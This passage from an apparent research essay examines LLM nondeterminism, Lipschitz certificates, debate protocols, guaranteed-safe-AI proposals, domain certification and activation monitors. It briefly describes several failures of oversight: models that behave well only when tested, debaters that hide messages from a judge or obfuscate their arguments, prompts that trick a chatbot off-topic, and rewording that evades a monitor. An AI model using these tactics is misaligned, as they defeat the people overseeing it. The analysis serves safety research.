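Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces most of the variation on ordinary servers to batch size, the number of requests processed together. The order in which the server's software adds numbers changes with batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. The lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in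 "New York City".

When the lab switched to software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this method.

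Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect of numerical precision by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups that differed in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size. On a set of mathematics problems, more than 90 percent of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers differed between setups when the model computed in bfloat16, the 16-bit format described earlier, compared with 2.2 percent when it used 32-bit numbers.

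The differences affected scores too. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, this model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was 1.71 points. Yuan and colleagues also tested storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than full 32-bit operation.

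In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run. In another run, the two were practically tied at 46.65 percent, and the model wrote "have". The probabilities imply that the logit of "know" fell by 0.125 relative to the others. That is exactly the distance between neighboring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step in one logit is probably enough to explain the change.

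Such coarse steps also create exact ties. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models on the same hardware in two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and the more precise FP16. Between 49 and 100 percent of the answers differed, depending on the model and task. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, 59 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems differed. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied at the point where the answers split. At comparable points in the answers that agreed, the median margin was about 5.9.

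Accumulated rounding error in the layers did not distinguish the steps where the answers split from those where they didn't. Changing the format typically moved TinyLlama's logits by only 0.026, which is harmless unless the margin is about that small. But Du and colleagues found a margin below 0.001 at 0.7 to 1.4 percent of steps, close to the 1 percent assumed earlier for the greedy certificate. That certificate fails at an exact tie, however small the permitted logit change is.

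Many of the resulting differences don't matter. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote short programs in both formats, the text was identical in 26.2 percent of cases, but the programs passed or failed the same tests in 97.6 percent. The differences mattered more in mathematics, where 19 of the same model's 100 answers changed between right and wrong, even though its accuracy was 27 percent in one format and 28 percent in the other.

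A smaller Lipschitz constant could have prevented only some of these splits. It would limit how much the layers amplify rounding errors, but it would not prevent ties created when the hardware rounds the final logits. When Du and colleagues recomputed the output matrix in 32 bits at steps with a margin below 0.001, the share of identical TinyLlama answers rose from 41 to 63 percent. They attribute 29 of the original 59 splits to errors accumulated in the layers, and less amplification might have prevented some of those.

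Dividing the logits by a constant would lower L but achieve nothing, because floating-point rounding errors are proportional to the numbers being rounded and would shrink along with the margins. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, 2.2 percent of the answers still diverged in the 32-bit format, whose rounding steps are about 65,000 times finer than those of bfloat16. Fixing the order of addition eliminated the variation on the lab's server without any limit on the weights.

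Rounding also complicates the measurement of Lipschitz constants. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) describes three ranges of input change. The smallest changes are lost to rounding and leave the output constant. For somewhat larger changes, rounding differences dominate the result. Above that range, the output reflects the real change in the input. If an input change of 0.000001 makes one logit round to a value 0.125 higher, the measured slope is 125,000, although the function defined by the weights may be nearly flat there. Tests with very small changes therefore need high precision to keep rounding from distorting the measured slope.

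### How much a tighter bound could gain

Measured sensitivity is far below the calculated upper bounds, so much tighter bounds may be possible. The small activations observed in the transformer with the bound of 10^264 also suggest this. But sampling cannot prove such a bound. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts cause no extreme jump in the output, one can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 percent of prompts from the same source would cause one. That could still be about 3,000 prompts in a million. The sample gives no limit for prompts that an attacker has searched for.

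Certificates for text would still be of limited use even if the global Lipschitz constant were calculated exactly. Suppose that in some prompt, replacing one word with another at right angles to it (a distance of 1.41) moves the logit for "yes" from 5 above the logit for "no" to 5 below it. The gap has changed by 10, so at least one of the two logits has moved by 5 or more. If output changes are measured by the largest change in any single logit, the Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 5/1.41, or about 3.5.

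The certified radius in this norm is the margin divided by twice the constant. For any other prompt with a margin of 5, the radius is then at most 0.71. In the models that Jia and colleagues measured, the median token's nearest neighbor was between 1.02 and 1.26 away. The same limit applies to any margin that one such swap can reverse. A global certificate could therefore cover replacements only for tokens with unusually close neighbors, or for prompts where the margin is larger than any that a single word can reverse.

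## What a safety argument could take from a bound

Even if researchers overcame every obstacle described so far and could certify a language model's answers over a wide range of prompts, the certificates would show only that the answers are stable. A stable answer can still be wrong or harmful. Brau and colleagues explain that if a classifier is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong for nearby inputs. Proving a prediction correct would require the right answer to be available while the model runs, and they write that no current method comes close to providing such a proof.

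Likewise, if a model gives working instructions for making a poison in response to an unaltered prompt, a certificate around that prompt proves that the model will still give them after small changes to the wording.

### What else a proof of safety needs

To get from stability to safety, an argument needs at least three more premises:

1. A specification determines which answers are harmful.
2. Someone has verified that harmful answers are very unlikely on a set of reference prompts.
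3. Every prompt the model will receive is close to a reference prompt, under a distance for which the bound keeps the answers similar.

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of at most h on every reference prompt, and moving to a nearby new prompt changes no logit by more than δ at any step. As shown earlier, each token's probability then grows by a factor of at most e^(2δ). An answer of T tokens is a product of T such probabilities, so a harmful answer to the new prompt has a probability of at most

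h · e^(2δT).

If h is one in a million, δ is 0.002 and T is 1,000, the factor is about 55 and the limit is 0.0055 percent. For rare harms, this limit is much tighter than the one from total variation distance, which allows a rise of about 3 percentage points with the same δ.

In the strongest version of this hope, a finite number of tests would yield a proof about untested prompts. Such proofs would fill a gap left by testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. It adds that testing has trouble ruling out a model that recognizes tests and behaves well only during them. With a small enough δ, a model couldn't behave well on a tested prompt and badly on a close neighbor.

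The third premise is subject to the distance problem for prompts. If δ is 0.002 for a swap of two tokens whose embeddings are at right angles, it is only about 1.4 times as large for a complete rewrite in the norm of Newhouse and colleagues. One reference prompt would then be enough to prove that harmful answers have a probability below 0.03 percent on every prompt of the same length, but as with the coupling argument, the proof works only for a model whose output barely depends on its prompt.

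Establishing the second premise takes a lot of sampling. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that h is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million sampled answers to the same prompt, none of them harmful. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 3 billion tokens per reference prompt. The labeler, whether human or automated, must also very rarely miss a harmful answer.

The first premise is hard to satisfy because the set of harmful answers depends on the prompt. "Yes, you can take these together" is fine when the question names two medicines that are safe together, but it could be dangerous if one of them is replaced with another. The formula only limits the probability of a fixed set of answers. Stability can therefore cause harm by making the model repeat an answer that was safe for the original prompt but isn't for the new one.

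### Debate and the sensitivity of arguments

Some safety proposals use a sensitivity bound, but they apply it to the way an argument combines human judgments. In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question too complex for a person to check, and a human judge settles only a small part of the dispute.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats the task as a computation with T steps. Some steps require a human judgment, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. People disagree, so each such question has some probability of a "yes" answer. The computation is K-Lipschitz if changing each of these probabilities by at most ε always changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than K·ε.

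For example, suppose a computation returns "yes" only if people answer "yes" to all of 100 questions. If they almost always do, K has to be around 100, because small doubts about each answer add up. If the computation instead goes by the majority of the 100 answers, and each is "yes" with probability 0.9, a K of about 2 is enough.

One debater, here called the proponent, claims that the computation returns "yes," and a critic disputes this. The debate goes as follows:

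1. At each step, the proponent states the probability that the step's result is 1 rather than 0.
2. Both debaters contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the result, so neither debater can control it alone.
3. The critic may stop the debate at any step by objecting to the stated probability.
4. After an objection, the judge collects many human answers to that one question. The proponent wins if the share of "yes" answers is close enough to the stated probability, and otherwise the critic wins.
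5. If the critic never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate.

Under the theorem, the honest debater can win with a probability of at least 3/5, whatever the opponent does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome makes this more reliable. The number of human answers grows with K² because the stated probabilities must be accurate to within about 1/K, and measuring a probability that precisely takes about K² answers. This number doesn't depend on T, but every T-step computation satisfies the definition with a K proportional to T, so the protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T.

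The constants are large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, which the paper lists among the points worth relaxing.

K depends on the instructions that the debaters carry out, not on embeddings, and the distance is the largest change in how people would answer any question. A transformer with a bound of 10^264 can be used in such a debate, and training one with a bound of 10 wouldn't lower K. So the theorem doesn't show that a Lipschitz transformer would make debate any safer, although Newhouse and colleagues cite this as a possible use.

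This protocol requires the proponent to write out an argument that a person could in principle check in full. A shorter debate would split a claim into subclaims and pursue only one of them, but a dishonest proponent can exploit this. For example, a quick test can show that a huge number isn't prime even when finding its factors is infeasible. A proponent who claims that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and say that no range contains one. The critic knows that some range must contain a factor but can't find out which, so the critic doesn't know which subclaim to pursue.

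*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting the critic assign a probability to each subclaim. The proponent must then show that a particular probability is too high or too low, and the critic wins if neither debater can locate an error. The paper's sensitivity condition, ρ-stability, requires that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. For example, when two-thirds of the studies on a drug support it, overturning the majority means discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4.

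In this protocol, the stability condition is needed for usefulness but not for safety. If an argument isn't stable, an honest proponent may lose, but a dishonest one still can't win on average. A mistaken stability assumption is therefore much less dangerous than a mistaken Lipschitz bound in a certificate, which would make the certificate false. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by how that preprint defined stability. The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be a very weak training signal. With ρ = 4 and ten levels of subclaims, it is about one four-millionth of the largest possible payoff.

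*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question rather than an average over questions. In its protocol, the critic can win by showing that the proponent's argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If the claim is false, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. If an argument branches into 99 papers at each of three levels, checking everything would take 970,299 papers. With ρ = 4 and a false original claim, a random path through the three levels ends at a false claim at least once in 64 attempts on average.

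Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can reduce this requirement by more than a constant factor. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one false paper overturns the majority and ρ rises to 50. Li and colleagues consider it natural to distrust such delicate arguments when every step relies on fuzzy judgment, but many safety claims are delicate in this way. A program is secure only if none of its parts has a hole, so ρ equals the number of parts unless the proponent can find redundant evidence, such as several independent tests of each part.

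Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can have harmful effects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a proponent in the K-Lipschitz protocol can shift its stated probabilities slightly, stay within the judge's tolerance and still win. Over many steps, these shifts can convey more and more information about something unrelated to the question. More generally, a debater can choose which true claims to present and how to frame them. Holland and colleagues propose checking for deviations that persist across steps. The check adds to the judge's work, and it limits the strategy they studied but doesn't rule out other hidden messages.

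### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems in critical uses should come with quantitative safety guarantees, built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification would include avoiding collisions.

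A Lipschitz bound on a language model relates the model's inputs to its outputs. It doesn't cover what happens afterwards, so it can't replace the world model or the specification. The paper's main text doesn't mention Lipschitz bounds, but they could help in two places.

The verifier is one part of a safety argument that could use a Lipschitz bound. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. Level 8 requires calculating how much a finite set of tests leaves uncovered. A Lipschitz bound makes this calculation possible for a component with a few continuous inputs, because each test then covers a region of inputs around the one tested.

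Suppose a controller takes two measurements between 0 and 1 and sends a motor a command that must stay below 1. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 10,201 points, and every possible input is within 0.005 of one of them in both measurements. If the controller has L = 5, with distance measured by the larger of the two changes, no command can exceed the command at the nearest grid point by more than 0.025. So if the commands at all the grid points are below 0.975, every possible command is below 1. All three premises hold here: the specification is a number, the tests are quick to run, and the grid covers the whole input range. The method doesn't scale to many measurements, though, since six would need about 10^12 tests.

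A safety argument could also use a bound in the world model, where it can limit how prediction errors build up. Suppose a learned model's predictions are off by at most 0.01 per step. If the system it describes has a Lipschitz bound of 0.9 per step, the total error never exceeds 0.1. With a bound of 1.1, it can reach about 11.6 after 50 steps. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a proposal for world models that software can formally analyze, cites research on learned models with a measurable error of this general kind.

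In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) stresses that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. Even with an accurate world model, a system can make unsafe decisions because of faulty observations, memory, planning or execution.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately by saying that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent, so guarantees over many steps need very reliable models. The paper also argues that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate prediction is possible. It notes that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world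 model at least makes them explicit.

The argument from dangerous plans is the weakest of these. It suggests that an accurate model of human behavior can exist, but people also need to be able to audit it, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that such a model may not be both accurate and interpretable. They suggest verifying safety for each of a set of possible human behaviors. For a general chatbot, a realistic set might include the misuse of almost any answer, in which case hardly any answer would pass.

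### A guarantee that holds for every prompt

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) obtains a guarantee for all prompts without a Lipschitz bound. Its method, VALID, is designed for chatbots with a narrow purpose. An attacker might, for example, trick a chatbot meant to answer health questions into helping with tax fraud.

VALID adds a much smaller language model, the guide, which is trained only on text from the intended domain and runs without the user's prompt. The main model drafts an answer, and both models compute its probability. The system rejects the draft if the main model's probability is more than 2^(kN) times the guide's, where N is the answer's length in tokens and k is a chosen threshold. After a set number of rejected drafts, the system declines to answer.

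The proof is short. Let G(y) be the guide's probability for an answer y. A single attempt can produce y only if the main model's probability for y is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so it produces y with at most that probability. With up to m attempts, the probability is at most

m · 2^(kN) · G(y).

This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so no prompt can get around it. With k = 5 and one attempt, the limit for a 50-token answer about tax fraud is about 10^−105 if the guide gives the answer's tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of 1 in 4,096. For a medical answer of the same length with an average of 1 in 16, the limit is above 1, so it restricts nothing.

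VALID thus avoids the dilemma that a small Lipschitz bound creates. The guide's output does not depend on the prompt, but the main model can still change its answer whenever a "not" is added or removed, as long as the answer stays on topic.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, Shakespeare's plays and computer-science news. When they set the threshold so that the system rejected 10 percent of on-topic answers, 95 percent of the off-topic test answers in each domain had a limit below 10^−10. In the medical test, the main model had 8 billion parameters and the guide had 184 million. The main model alone scored 73.4 percent on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions. Requiring a limit of 10^−5 on every off-topic answer in the test set lowered the score to 66.7 percent, and requiring 10^−10 lowered it to 47.7 percent, because the system rejected more correct answers.

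The main weakness is that the limit applies to one exact text at a time. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10^−9 for a service that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. This works for a single forbidden text, but if there are 1,000, each with a limit of 10^−9, the service could produce one of them about 300 times a year.

The paper treats summing the limits over all forbidden texts as intractable and instead uses the worst case in a finite test set. Its proof still gives a combined limit for all forbidden texts of length N, equal to m · 2^(kN) times the guide's total probability of writing any of them. With k = 5 and N = 50, 2^(kN) is about 10^75, so the limit is vacuous unless the guide would write a forbidden text of that length less than once in 10^75 attempts, which nobody could confirm by sampling.

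VALID also restricts an answer's topic more than its content. Emde and colleagues expect that the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical chatbot could still recommend a dangerous dose. Because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input, a tax chatbot might answer "Once a year" to a question about how often to shower. The system also has to run the guide on every draft, and it may need several drafts per answer.

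### Changes to the weights and small monitors

Sensitivity bounds are more promising when the prompt stays fixed and the weights change. For example, developers often quantize a finished model, rounding its weights to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. They have both sets of weights, so they can compute the exact distance between them, and no attacker chooses the change. Newhouse and colleagues list quantization among the uses of bounds on sensitivity to weights.

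Suppose rounding changes one weight matrix, and the change has spectral norm e. If the vectors entering that matrix have length at most R and the layers after it have a Lipschitz bound L, the output changes by at most L · e · R. With e = 0.001, R = 1 and L = 10, that is 0.01. When rounding changes several matrices, their contributions add up. Newhouse and colleagues point out that sensitivity to weight changes is linked to sensitivity to input changes, because the effect of a change in early weights depends on how much the later layers amplify their inputs. For a model with a bound of 10^264, this calculation would probably give a limit too large to be useful.

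If the bound were small, it could support a safety argument. For example, if a proof showed that rounding moves no logit by more than 0.0002 on any prompt, the formula h · e^(2δT) would limit the increase in the probability of a harmful 1,000-token answer to a factor of at most 1.5. Because the comparison is between two models on the same prompt, no reference prompt has to be near the user's, and the set of harmful answers stays the same. The model can also respond to its prompt as strongly as before. A developer could therefore carry over a safety evaluation of the original model to the rounded one, although the proof wouldn't make the original any safer.

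Newhouse and colleagues also list private training as a use. The trainer adds noise so that the finished model reveals little about any single training record, and the amount of noise depends on how much one record can alter an update to the weights. If no record's gradient is longer than 1, replacing one record in a batch of 1,000 moves the average gradient by at most 0.002, and the trainer can scale the noise to that. A Lipschitz bound can guarantee a limit on gradient length in advance, but the usual method enforces one for any network by shortening long gradients. Specifying the desired property is not a problem here, because differential privacy is itself a limit on sensitivity.

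A small monitor that reads a model's internal activations and scores them for signs of harm can also have a known bound. If the monitor computes a weighted sum, its Lipschitz bound L is the length of its weight vector. When the score is above the alarm threshold by s, turning off the alarm requires moving the activations by at least s/L. That protects against rounding and small noise. But a user who rewords a request can move the activations much further, because the monitor's bound doesn't limit how much the main model's activations change with the wording. The developer still has to show that the monitor detects harm.
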